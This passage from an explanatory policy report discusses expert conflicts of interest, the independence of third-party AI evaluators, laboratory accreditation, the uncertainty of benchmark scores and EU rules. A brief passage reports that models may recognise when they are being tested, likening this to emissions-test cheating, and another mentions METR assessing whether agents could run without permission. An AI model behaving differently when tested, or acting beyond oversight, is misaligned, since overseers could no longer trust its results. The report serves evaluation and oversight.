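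Even full disclosure of an expert's ties doesn't settle how anyone will deal with them. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* notes that the United Nations' panel named its funders, including three governments and the Omidyar Network Fund, but didn't say how much they gave. The article argues that naming donors doesn't manage their influence. In September, Ahmed's (2026) *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* reported that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest after an investigation of the panel's links to people who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic.

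### Scoring rules

An outsider can also change the conditions under which experts give their opinions, for example by scoring their forecasts with a proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, experts get their best expected score by reporting exactly what they believe. One example is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

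Suppose the engineer privately thinks there is a 0.3 chance that her company's next model will pass a certain test. If she reports 0.3, her expected score is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. If she reports 0.6, it is 0.3 × 0.4² + 0.7 × 0.6² = 0.30. In general, the expected penalty for misreporting is the square of the difference between her report and her belief. A large exaggeration therefore adds a large penalty, but one of five percentage points adds only 0.0025.

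The rule fails when she has more to gain elsewhere. Suppose the committee pays her $1,000 minus $1,000 times her score, so that reporting 0.6 costs her $90 on average. If every ten percentage points she adds to her public forecast also raise the value of her shares by $60, reporting 0.6 earns her $180 on the shares. That is her most profitable forecast, since above 0.6 each extra point costs her more than it earns. Multiplying the committee's payment by ten would cut her most profitable exaggeration from 30 points to three. It would be cheaper to keep her forecast confidential, so that it can't affect the share price.

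Neither change would help if she sincerely believed 0.6. Confidentiality and pay for accuracy didn't stop the advisers in Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman's experiment from leaning towards their clients. Scoring also requires a question that somebody can settle soon enough for the reward to matter, which rules out most forecasts about mid-century.

### Adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, experts who disagree design a test together and agree beforehand what each result would mean. The engineer and a contract programmer who competes for the same work could choose 40 unpublished projects, set a time limit, and decide whether the model may ask the customer questions. She might predict at least 20 successes and he at most ten. Each has a reason to object to rules that favour the other, and once they have signed, neither can reject the time limit because of the score.

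In the dispute over Chatbot Arena, for example, the two sides could have agreed, before anyone ran a simulation, on how to separate luck from real differences in quality.

This method is slow, and it depends on both sides wanting an answer. A developer that benefits from uncertainty can refuse to provide the model. The two experts may also share a bias that neither will challenge. For instance, the engineer and the programmer both earn their living from software, and might both choose projects that are tidier than most customers' code. If the model finishes 15 projects, a number between their two predictions, they may still disagree about what the result means.

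### Recusal

Recusal keeps someone with a stake out of a decision, but the people deciding can still hear from them. The engineer could explain the test results to the committee, answer questions and leave before the members discuss whether the model needs a licence. The committee would have her knowledge without giving her a vote, but she could still influence what the members believe. If no one else in the room understands the results, they may simply adopt her view.

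People also fail to recuse themselves. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that 11% of the papers handled by editors with ties to the social media companies were by those editors' current or recent co-authors, although journals expect editors to pass such papers to someone else.

Recusal can bias a panel if the rules exclude one side more often than the other, as in Bero and Grundy's example of the US drug regulator. A committee on AI could become biased in the same way if it excluded well-known critics for their opinions but accepted professors who receive free computing from a developer.

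Rules that list specific ties will also miss some. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the employment check in AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations, overlooks recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. In his invented example, a developer offers an evaluator who is still testing its model a job at four times his current salary. A longer list would catch that offer, but it would also exclude more of the people who have worked closely with the leading models.

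## Why bring in an outside evaluator, and what makes one independent?

Discounts, disclosure and scoring rules help legislators make better use of an interested expert's judgement, while third-party evaluation gives them a judgement from someone else. The argument for it is that developers have a stake in their claims about what AI can do, and those claims guide important decisions. Much of the evidence is confidential, so published material alone isn't enough to check the claims. A competent outsider with access to the evidence and no stake in the result can check them for everyone else.

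### Objections to each step

Buyers may not need an outside evaluator. A hospital that tries a model on a month of its own records will probably learn more about whether to buy it than it would from any published evaluation. But the hospital can't try an unreleased model, and it has little reason to test whether the model would help a stranger break into someone else's network. Regulators and insurers do need to know such things, and developers base some of their own precautions on the answers. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic was right that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

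Most rules on AI leave the checking to developers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts 136 relevant provisions. Of these, 90 provide for self-assessment and 30 allow assessment by an independent third party, with some offering a choice between the two. Requirements for outside review mostly come from older rules on finance and data protection. For example, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates requires that qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of financial institutions' AI suppliers every year.

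A developer has a commercial reason to be honest when somebody will eventually expose false claims, because customers leave and investors sue. For example, readers know how far OpenAI's score for Astra depended on the harness because the ARC Prize Foundation ran its own tests. A developer could cite this incentive as an objection to outside evaluation, but fear for its reputation restrains it more when outsiders can catch its mistakes, which is a reason to have outside evaluation.

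Developers could also publish more, but according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), some of the evidence could help malicious actors, and details of training and computing power are commercially sensitive. A sceptic may suspect that developers sometimes withhold evidence because it is embarrassing, and bringing in an evaluator doesn't fully remove that suspicion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to tell readers about the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. Readers still have to trust METR's account of that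 evidence and Anthropic's reasons for withholding it.

Developers worry that evaluators will leak confidential information. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which limits access to certain people inside the organisation. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and the security firms they hire to attack their networks. They suggest that a few auditors could read the most sensitive material on the developer's premises under a strict nondisclosure agreement.

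Such measures reduce the risk of a leak, but the risk grows with the number of evaluators. If each of five organisations independently had a 2% chance of a leak in a given year, the chance of at least one would be nearly 10% (1 − 0.98⁵). Evaluators also have to keep their test questions secret. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes researchers at Google DeepMind on an arrangement in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".

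Lack of expertise is a more serious problem, because many of the people who know frontier models best work for the developers. But outsiders can still find faults. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and judged that its section on automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion. One weakness was a survey about use of the model, which METR criticised for its sample size and question framing. A good statistician could spot those faults without having trained a model. METR's own trial with programmers had also given it particular reason to doubt people's impressions of how much AI helps them.

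Sometimes neither outside evaluators nor a developer's own researchers can settle a question. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence in the October assessment had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure about it.

### False reassurance

An evaluation can do harm if it makes people overconfident. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

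Suppose one in five of developers' safety claims is wrong. An evaluator with deep access catches 80% of the wrong claims, while one with a few days' access to the public product catches 20%, and neither ever rejects a correct claim. The chance that a claim is wrong falls from 20% to about 5% if the first evaluator approves it, but only to about 17% if the second does. Both can truthfully call their reports independent, and a legislator who mistakes the second kind for the first will underestimate the chance of error by more than a factor of three.

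Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state how much assurance each audit provides, and propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for doing so. AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for all frontier developers. Auditors at the lower levels depend heavily on what the company tells them, and can mainly judge a particular system. AAL-2, the near-term goal for the leading companies, gives auditors more non-public information and has them look at risks across the whole company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't feasible yet. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

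The engineer who showed legislators the logs of 20 runs from a batch of 60 would face more thorough audits at higher levels. At AAL-1, an auditor might check the 20 logs she handed over. At AAL-2, the auditor might interview her colleagues and learn about the other 40. An AAL-4 auditor would also need to be sure that nobody had deleted another batch.

Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when the conditions behind them change, because an accurate finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. They have an interest in the proposal. Brundage, who once led policy research at OpenAI, now heads an institute that promotes such audits, and several other contributors work for evaluators that could gain business from them.

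Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, recommends third-party assessment "where appropriate", which in practice leaves much of the decision to the developer. The assurance levels wouldn't fix that, because they describe how deeply an auditor looked, not whether the auditor had a reason to want a particular answer.

### Eight kinds of dependence

An evaluator can depend on a developer in several ways, and being free of one tie says little about the others.

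| Kind of tie | What to ask | What a quick check could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Who owns the evaluator, and what shares do its staff hold? | A rival of the developer has invested in the evaluator |
| Payment | Who pays, and does the sum depend on the result? | The fee is fixed, but the developer also buys consulting |
| Personnel | Where did the staff work before, and where might they go next? | A tester is discussing a job with the developer |
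| Choice of method | Who picks the tasks, tools and time limits? | The evaluator picks the tasks, but from the developer's list |
| Control of publication | Who can delay, cut or block the report? | The developer can't block the report but can redact its evidence |
| Infrastructure | Who supplies the computing power, data and model? | Donors pay the salaries, but the developer supplies free use of the model |
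| Future access | Who decides whether the evaluator can come back? | Nobody has threatened anything |
| Social or ideological closeness | Who are the testers' friends, and what do they already believe? | Staff of both organisations share a building |

METR is funded by donations, although developers have given it access to models and free tokens. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without anyone's knowledge or permission. None of the four companies had the right to approve the report, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But they could redact non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions. Any company could also withdraw silently before approving the release of its information,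 so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left.

METR says its work "relies on developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies". The need to maintain these relationships influenced the option to withdraw and which redactions METR contested. METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and each of these choices is defensible, but Moore and colleagues argue that an auditor's drift begins with small accommodations of this kind.

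Developers have recently begun to accept embedded assessment, in which outsiders work inside a company with access close to that of its own staff. AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out what would make this credible. Frontier developers should neither own nor govern the evaluator, have no other significant business with it, and never make its reward depend on its findings. The evaluator should have full editorial control. An evaluator could meet all these conditions and still have a strong desire to be invited back by the developer.

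Friendships are harder to regulate. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, and quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also shared a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges contrasts this with accountancy, where having lived with or dated someone would generally disqualify an accountant from auditing them. METR's disclosure helps readers judge these ties, but an evaluator's staff may still be reluctant to embarrass people they know socially.

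*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have also attacked some evaluators for being close to effective altruism. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that many members of the AI Evaluator Forum grew with the movement's funding and have exchanged staff and board members with one another and with industry. Shared beliefs and friendships can bias an evaluator in different ways. Someone who fears a catastrophe may be quick to see a model as dangerous, while someone with friends at the developer may be slow to see its staff as careless. These biases don't necessarily cancel out, because an evaluator with both could exaggerate what the model can do and also how well the company is handling it.

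The open letter's request for several evaluators who are free to report where they disagree makes more sense than a ban on evaluators with particular beliefs. Having several helps only if they don't all come from the same circle.

### Who controls what the test runs on

An evaluator who writes all the questions may still need someone else's computers. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examine this problem in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, using a framework called PAAI (power, access, adequacy and independence).

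Control over an evaluation takes two forms. Design authority means deciding what to test and how to score it, while infrastructure authority means controlling the computing power, data, funding and access to models. Access raises the question of what terms the evaluator must accept, such as time limits and restrictions on publishing. Adequacy depends on whether the resources are good enough for the purpose and whether the test suits the setting where people will use the system. To count as independent, an evaluator must be able to choose its targets, publish its findings, keep testing later models and probe for serious faults without risking its access.

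| | Evaluator controls the infrastructure | Others control the infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| **Evaluator designs the test** | Constrained independence: it can run its own tests, within its budget | Dependent innovation: it can't run or sustain the tests it designs |
| **Others design the test** | Execution without design: it runs other people's tests | Extractive collaboration: it contributes data or tasks to other people's work |

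Adan and colleagues applied the framework to 12 African evaluation projects and to three joint tests by an international network of government AI safety institutes. In a 2025 test of AI agents, researchers at Kenya's institute wrote new tasks about fraud and phishing, and translated and annotated data in Kiswahili. Its staff were among the report's credited authors, but Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and there is no record of Kenya running a model. In all three tests, the institutes that led also ran the models.

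No project that had design authority without infrastructure authority achieved more than partial independence. That finding follows partly from the definitions, since Adan and colleagues don't count an evaluator as fully independent if it can't continue without its supplier's goodwill. The sample is also small, and two of the 12 projects didn't involve running models. The framework still provides useful questions to ask richer evaluators, many of which can't test an unreleased model unless its developer lets them.

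Adan and colleagues count a charitable grant as the evaluator's own resource, because the donor can't take it back at will during the funded period, but they count a developer's free credits as only partly the evaluator's own. This classification is reasonable for measuring who can stop a test halfway, but it would miss a donor's conflict of interest, such as owning shares in the developer.

### What AEF-1 requires

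The AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, on 4 December 2025. Transluce's *Governance* says that the non-profit evaluator founded and chairs the forum. METR and SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, were also founding members, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), and the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of the standard. So the rules for what counts as independent evaluation were written by evaluators, who know the work but also have an interest in rules they can meet.

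Adan and colleagues summarise the working conditions that independent evaluation requires. Evaluators need to be able to put open-ended queries to the model at least, and ideally to have access to its internal workings. They need enough computing power to explore and to repeat tests, and enough time to be thorough. They must also be free to decide the scope, the methods and how to present the results. An evaluator with one afternoon and a fixed list of prompts couldn't credibly judge whether a model can finish week-long programming projects, even if it had no financial ties to the developer.

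The standard separately requires that the company whose system is being tested has not exercised organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and that the evaluator clearly discloses potential conflicts of interest. A checklist covers specific conflicts, including whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the company or a direct competitor.

AEF-1 applies to one evaluation at a time. It can establish that an evaluator had enough access for that evaluation, but an evaluator that expects to need access again next year may still be influenced by that need.

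### Bak-Coleman's objections

In his December 2026 critique, Bak-Coleman complains that AEF-1 is about 19 pages long, while medical journal editors use a conflict-of-interest policy of about one page. The comparison is a little unfair, because AEF-1 also covers access, computing power and method. His objections to AEF-1's specific questions are stronger.

Bak-Coleman gives real examples of what the employment question misses by covering only simultaneous jobs. He reports that during METR's October assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the checklist answer was still "No". That answer was accurate, since talks aren't employment. His source is the disclosures section of METR's own report, so METR seems to have told readers about the talks anyway. The example is therefore better evidence of a gap in the question than of dishonesty by METR.

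Another of his examples concerns a researcher who left OpenAI for METR and then contributed to the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. The report's checklist doesn't mention the earlier job. METR's policy is to disclose conflicts it hasn't mitigated, so it may have thought this one posed no problem. Readers could better judge whether it did if AEF-1 had a look-back period, as the journal *PNAS* does for interests within the previous 48 months. The same rule might have covered a former OpenAI consultant who contributed to the company's system card for GPT-4o and later co-wrote a Transluce report evaluating the model.

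A further gap is that AEF-1 bars the company under test from controlling the evaluator, but doesn't expressly bar that company's competitors from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, an interpretability company, in April 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI announced Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Any bias from such a stake would probably make Goodfire harsher towards OpenAI, which would still be a reason to doubt its findings.

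Bak-Coleman also objects that the standard is too lenient about relatives, friends and colleagues, lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and can't deal with the incentive created by future access. He illustrates most of these problems with a story about two siblings, Ann and Andy, who start an AI company and ask their father to invest. Andy then gives Ann his shares, leaves, and sets up an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity. While Andy is evaluating the company, Ann offers him a far better-paid job, with new shares to match the ones he gave away. Andy also fears that a harsh report would lose him future evaluations. He writes a favourable one and takes the job. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question in AEF-1's checklist would catch any of this.

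| Andy's tie | A rule that would catch it | What the rule would cost |
|---|---|---|
| He used to work for the company | A cooling-off period before he can evaluate it | Evaluators lose people who know the company's models |
| His sister holds his old shares | Disclosure of siblings' shares | Staff have to ask relatives about their finances |
| His father funds him and may own part of the company | Disclosure of donors' investments | Some donors may refuse |
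| His sister offers him a job | Immediate disclosure and withdrawal from the evaluation | Somebody has to take over halfway through |
| He wants the company to use him again | Access that the company can't withdraw | The company loses some control over who sees its secrets |

AEF-1's general duty to disclose potential conflicts should still apply to Andy. An honest evaluator would report the shares and the job offer even if there were no box for them. But the boxes still matter because people often consider their own ties irrelevant.

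Brundage and colleagues propose rules that would do better. These include mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms to stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor, and cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between industry and auditing. The cooling-off periods would cover both Andy's old job and his new one. Whether "financial relationships" include a sister's shares or a father's investments would depend on how the disclosure rule was worded.

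Disclosure alone would leave Andy in charge of the evaluation, so he should also recuse himself. Bak-Coleman notes that two American heart associations have a recusal rule for the panels that write their medical guidelines. Andy could explain the company's systems to a colleague, who would then write the findings. That would address the conflicts from his shares and job offer, which are his alone, but his colleague would want the company to invite their organisation back as much as he does.

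## How do accredited laboratories work, and can they test AI?

Nobody checked Andy's evaluation organisation before it judged his sister's company. Industries that test steel, food and medical devices have such a check, called accreditation, in which an authoritative body formally recognises that a laboratory or certifier is competent and impartial for a stated scope of work.

To test a spinal implant, a laboratory loads it in a machine and records the force at which it bends. A certifier uses that result and other evidence to decide whether the implant meets the requirements. An accreditation body checks that the laboratory can do the test properly and that the certifier decides fairly. Accreditation bodies also assess one another, so a buyer abroad can accept the laboratory's report without repeating the test. IAS, an American accreditor, states in *ISO/IEC Standard 17025* that it has signed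 such an arrangement, run by ILAC, an international association of accreditors. ILAC has since merged into a new association, Global ACI.

### Testing, inspection, certification and accreditation

Each activity has its own international standard, which applies to the organisation doing the work and not to the product.

| Activity | What the organisation does | Standard it has to meet |
|---|---|---|
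| Testing | Measures something by a stated method | ISO/IEC 17025 |
| Inspection | Examines an item and judges it, often using professional judgement | ISO/IEC 17020 |
| Product certification | Decides whether a product, process or service meets requirements | ISO/IEC 17065 |
| Management-system certification | Audits how a company organises its work | ISO/IEC 17021-1, with ISO/IEC 42006 added for AI |
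| Accreditation | Checks that the organisations above are competent and impartial | ISO/IEC 17011 |

### How a laboratory gets accredited

A laboratory applies for accreditation to do particular tests. The list of these tests is called its scope, and for KTL, a large South Korean laboratory, it runs to 361 pages. For one test of spinal implants, for example, KTL's accreditation covers forces up to 10 kilonewtons. *Testing Laboratories*, by South Korea's accreditor KOLAS, explains that customers get accredited reports only for work within the scope.

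A laboratory's name doesn't reliably show what it is accredited to test. NASK's *The ICT/AI Testing and Experimentation Facility Has Obtained PCA Accreditation* (2026) announces that a Polish laboratory with "AI" in its name has met ISO/IEC 17025, but the accreditation covers the security of internet-connected consumer devices.

The laboratory then has to look for risks to its impartiality, including those from its ownership, finances, contracts and staff, and show how it removes or reduces them. It has to do this continuously, so Andy's job offer would count even though it arrived halfway through an evaluation. But ISO/IEC 17025 doesn't stop a manufacturer from running its own accredited laboratory, so an accredited test can still be a first-party test. For example, KOLAS's *Suspension and withdrawal* register includes Fursys, a furniture maker.

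The laboratory must also show that its methods work. If it uses a published standard method, it has to prove that its staff and equipment can carry it out. If it invents or changes a method, it has to validate the method by collecting evidence that it suits its intended use.

Measurements need traceability, an unbroken chain of calibrations that links the laboratory's instruments to a recognised reference. A technician calibrates the force sensor in the bending machine against a more accurate sensor, which was itself calibrated against an even more accurate one, and so on up to a national standard. Each calibration adds some uncertainty. The laboratory estimates the total, along with the uncertainty from the samples and how staff handle them.

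Proficiency tests show whether these estimates are realistic. An organiser sends matching samples to several laboratories and compares their results, usually with a z-score. This is a result's distance from the accepted value, divided by the standard deviation the organiser allows. If the accepted strength of a steel bar is 500 megapascals and the allowed standard deviation is 10, a laboratory that reports 530 has a z-score of 3. By convention, a score of 3 or more means something has gone wrong, and 2 or less is satisfactory. Organisers can get accredited too, as the company LGC did in May, according to a certificate from UKAS (2026), the United Kingdom's accreditor.

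Finally, assessors read the laboratory's procedures, visit it and watch its staff at work. The laboratory corrects the faults they find, and other people at the accreditor decide whether to accredit it. The Singapore Accreditation Council's *SAC-SINGLAS 001* (2026) includes a flowchart for disputes over assessors' findings. Assessors return at least every two years, and the accreditor can suspend or withdraw accreditation for all or part of the laboratory's scope. KOLAS's public register listed 19 suspensions and withdrawals in 2026, some of them voluntary.

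### Certifying a company doesn't test its model

The best-known certificate for AI is for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its development and use of AI. UKAS explains that certifiers need accreditation to ISO/IEC 17021-1 to show that they are competent and impartial enough to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. The standards company BSI was the first to pass UKAS's process. ISO/IEC 42006, which the German accreditor DAkkS helped to write, adds requirements for certifiers that audit AI management systems.

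An auditor working to ISO/IEC 42001 checks, among other things, whether the company has assigned responsibility for its AI, assessed the risks and kept records. The auditor doesn't have to test the model on any tasks, so two companies can both earn the certificate even if one's model finishes 2 of 20 week-long programming projects and the other's finishes 18.

Such an audit can still make capability claims easier to check, although someone else has to count the successes. A company that keeps complete records will find it harder to show legislators only 20 of 60 logs.

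### What accreditors have approved for AI

The clearest case of accredited AI testing covers only classification. According to asiae.co.kr's *Dong-Eui University Busan IT Convergence Components Research Institute Expands AI Sector*, KOLAS has accredited a university laboratory in Busan for ISO/IEC TS 4213. This method measures how well machine-learning systems sort things, such as photographs, into categories. It suits an accredited laboratory because each photograph has a correct label and the system can stay fixed during the test. The laboratory and six others also joined a South Korean certification scheme for industrial AI, according to asiae.co.kr's *Dong-Eui University Busan IT Convergence Components Research Institute Designated*. The scheme's secretariat chose them, so this approval is separate from KOLAS's.

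Biometrics is another established field. Biometric Update's *CLR Labs wins ISO 17025 accreditation for biometrics testing across EU* describes a French laboratory's accreditation to test biometrics, digital identity and cybersecurity. In March 2026, the Dutch accreditor RvA accredited DEKRA (2026), a German testing and certification company, to assess AI systems that identify people at a distance, infer their emotions or sort them into categories by physical traits. Two weeks later, BSI (2026) announced that RvA had given it a temporary accreditation for AI biometric systems. This may be the "temporary accreditation under limiting conditions" in the rules of RvA (2025). Either company would still need an EU member state to designate it as a notified body before it could do the third-party assessments that the AI Act requires.

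In June, the American accreditor ANAB (2026) accredited its first inspection programme for the safety of robots and other physical AI. The programme belongs to the chip company NVIDIA and serves companies that build with Halos, NVIDIA's safety platform. NVIDIA therefore benefits if the systems it inspects look safe. The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020 allows both fully independent inspection bodies and those with ties to the products they inspect, and requires each body to declare which type it is. ANAB's announcement calls the programme impartial but doesn't give its type.

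Singapore has gone furthest in accrediting testers of generative AI. In October 2026, the AI Verify Foundation, a subsidiary of a government agency, accredited five firms to test AI applications. The firms are AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*). AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) reports that each is accredited only for specific kinds of testing.

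The AI Verify Foundation's accreditation programme for AI testers is looser than accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025. The foundation runs the programme itself, although Singapore has a separate national accreditor. The foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* lists technical competence, track record, finances, operational capacity and business scope as the criteria. It doesn't list impartiality, which accreditation is supposed to establish as well as competence, so a firm that depends on the developers it tests could meet all the published criteria. The foundation charges no fees and may introduce accredited firms to customers, which should help a young industry grow.

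Less accreditation for AI testing is available elsewhere. The American accreditor A2LA lists no programme specifically for AI, though a laboratory might get an AI method accredited under its information technology programme. Companies can launch assurance schemes before any accreditor has approved them. *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* (Singal, 2026) reports that one of BSI's new schemes covers the performance of large language models. A buyer should ask whether BSI's accreditation extends to that scheme. None of these announcements mentions testing whether a frontier model can break into a network or finish a week-long programming project.

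### How precise is a score of 80%?

An accredited laboratory has to estimate the uncertainty of its results, but AI developers often leave this estimate out. If a model answers 80% of 200 independent questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 200), or about 5.5 percentage points. Its success rate on similar questions is therefore probably between 74.5% and 85.5%. Another model that scores 84% on a different 200 questions isn't clearly better, because the margin of error on the difference between the two scores is about 7.5 points.

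The number of questions is only one influence on the margin:

| Test with a score of 80% | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 200 independent questions, one attempt each | 5.5 |
| 800 independent questions, one attempt each | 2.8 |
| 200 independent questions, ten attempts each | 3.2 |
| 200 questions in 40 groups of five similar ones, one attempt each | 9.6 |

The third row deals with variable outputs, since a language model can answer the same question correctly one time and wrongly the next. It assumes that the model always gets half the questions right and has a 60% chance on each of the others. Repeating the questions averages out this inconsistency, but even endless repetition would leave a 2.8-point margin of error, because a different set of 200 questions might be easier or harder.

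The fourth row assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the model's results on questions in the same group. Five questions about the same piece of code give the laboratory less information than five about different pieces, so the 200 questions provide only about as much information as 67 independent ones.

None of these margins allows for questions that the model saw in training. If half of the 200 questions had leaked, the model might score 95% on those and 65% on the rest. Its overall score would still be 80% and the calculated margin would barely change, but the result would be 15 points too high. Adding more questions from the same source wouldn't help. Keeping questions private reduces the risk, but a hosted model runs on the developer's computers, so the laboratory may have to send the developer its questions to run the test.

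The margin also doesn't show whether the test measures the right thing. A laboratory could report precisely that a model answers 80% of short coding questions correctly, and a legislator could still learn little about whether the model can finish a week-long project. *Best Practice*, a guide for third-party evaluators by ten governments' AI testers in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, tells evaluators to define what they want to measure before choosing a benchmark, and to justify the connection between the two.

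### How language models differ from steel bars

Test results for an AI product can go out of date faster than those for a steel bar, whose strength will be about the same next month, because a developer can replace the model behind the product's name overnight. Singapore's foundation warns that its accredited firms' assessments don't cover later updates. In a bulletin on AI used in testing and certification, UKAS (2026) says that systems that keep learning may need stricter and continuous validation. A laboratory testing AI would at least have to record the model's version, settings, safeguards and harness, and would often rely on the developer to say whether the version had changed.

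Laboratories that test AI also lack reference standards. A force sensor's calibration can be traced to a national standard, but there is no unit of AI capability. This needn't rule out accreditation, because ISO/IEC 17025 accepts agreed methods as references where traceability to physical units is impossible. A well-made benchmark could be such a reference for a while. But benchmarks can contain errors, as FrontierMath did, and they stop distinguishing between models once most models score close to 100%.

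Standards bodies have only begun to fill this gap. The South Korean research institute ETRI spent more than five years leading the work on ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, which adapts existing software-testing standards to AI. In April, Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) announced a proposal for ISO/IEC 42119-8, a method for testing generative AI. It would cover benchmarks and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

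Elicitation, the search for the limit of a model's ability, is difficult to accredit because testers have to adapt, for example by rewriting prompts that the model misunderstands. Accreditors want staff to follow the written method closely, so that two laboratories testing the same steel get about the same strength. Under the governments' guide, evaluators should score every model by the same rules, but may adjust the prompts to each model if they want its best performance, and should record each change and its effect. An accreditor could check those records, but would find it harder to judge whether a more skilful tester would have got better performance from the model.

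Models may also recognise that they are being tested, as GPT-5.5 sometimes seemed to when Apollo Research tested it. Car emissions laboratories faced a similar problem when Volkswagen installed software that detected emissions tests and reduced emissions only during them. A laboratory could follow the official procedure and still get a misleading result. Researchers exposed the cheating by measuring emissions on the road. The equivalent for AI would be to compare test results with records of how the model behaves for real customers, but developers usually control those records.

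### Is accreditation premature?

One argument for waiting is that accreditors have little to check AI laboratories against. DAkkS expects ISO/IEC 42007, which will give guidance on designing conformity assessment schemes for AI, in late 2027. The governments' guide covers automated tests with existing questions. It leaves out red teaming, most of the special problems of testing AI agents, and studies of how much a model helps people do something they couldn't do before. These matter most when testing for dangerous capabilities. If an accreditor approved a laboratory for such tests now, customers might trust the results more than the methods justify.

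The British government has so far concentrated on building up the field of AI assurance. According to UKAS, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) commits to professionalising AI assurance, improving skills and information sharing, and setting up an innovation fund. BMTA, a British measurement and testing association, reported in February 2026 that the National Physical Laboratory would lead a new Centre for AI Measurement under that fund. The laboratory maintains the country's physical measurement standards, so it is a sensible place to look for equivalent standards for AI.

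Waiting also has a drawback, because developers are already hiring outside assessors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that a White House agreement with AI companies calls for independent assessments without defining who is qualified to do them. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Desai suggests accreditation, where appropriate, as one way to verify competence and impartiality. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from this, but its interest does not change what the agreement leaves undefined.

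It seems better to start with narrow methods, because an accreditor then vouches only for work it can check. The laboratory in Busan shows that this is possible for classification. A sensible next scope would cover running a named benchmark on a recorded version of a language model, with a fixed harness, a stated margin of error and a fixed rule for blocked questions. Under that scope, a report on Claude Fable 5 would have to state whether its GPQA Diamond score included answers from the weaker fallback model.

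Evaluators who test whether AI can hack or complete week-long projects could already adopt the parts of ISO/IEC 17025 that don't require an agreed method, such as continually checking for risks to impartiality. They could also run a trial proficiency test in which five laboratories test the same version of a model on the same 40 unpublished projects, first with a shared harness and then each with its own. If their results in the first round differed by more than chance would explain, accreditation for that test would be premature. If they agreed in the first round but not in the second, an accreditor could approve laboratories to run the test with the shared harness, but not yet to find the limit of what a model can do.

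## When does EU law require outside assessment of a high-risk AI system?

Accreditation shows that a laboratory is fit to test something, but it doesn't oblige anyone to hire one. The European Union's AI Act requires outside assessment for a few kinds of AI. The Act came into force in 2024, and its rules on high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system. Even then, most providers (the companies that place AI systems on the market) will assess their own high-risk systems.

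### What counts as high-risk

An AI system can be "high-risk" under the EU AI Act because of what it is used for or because of the product it belongs to. Critical infrastructure is only one part of this category.

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare benefits, policing, migration, and the courts and elections. Annex I lists EU safety laws for products such as lifts, toys and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk under Annex I if it is one of these products, or a safety component of one, and the law covering that product requires a third-party conformity assessment.

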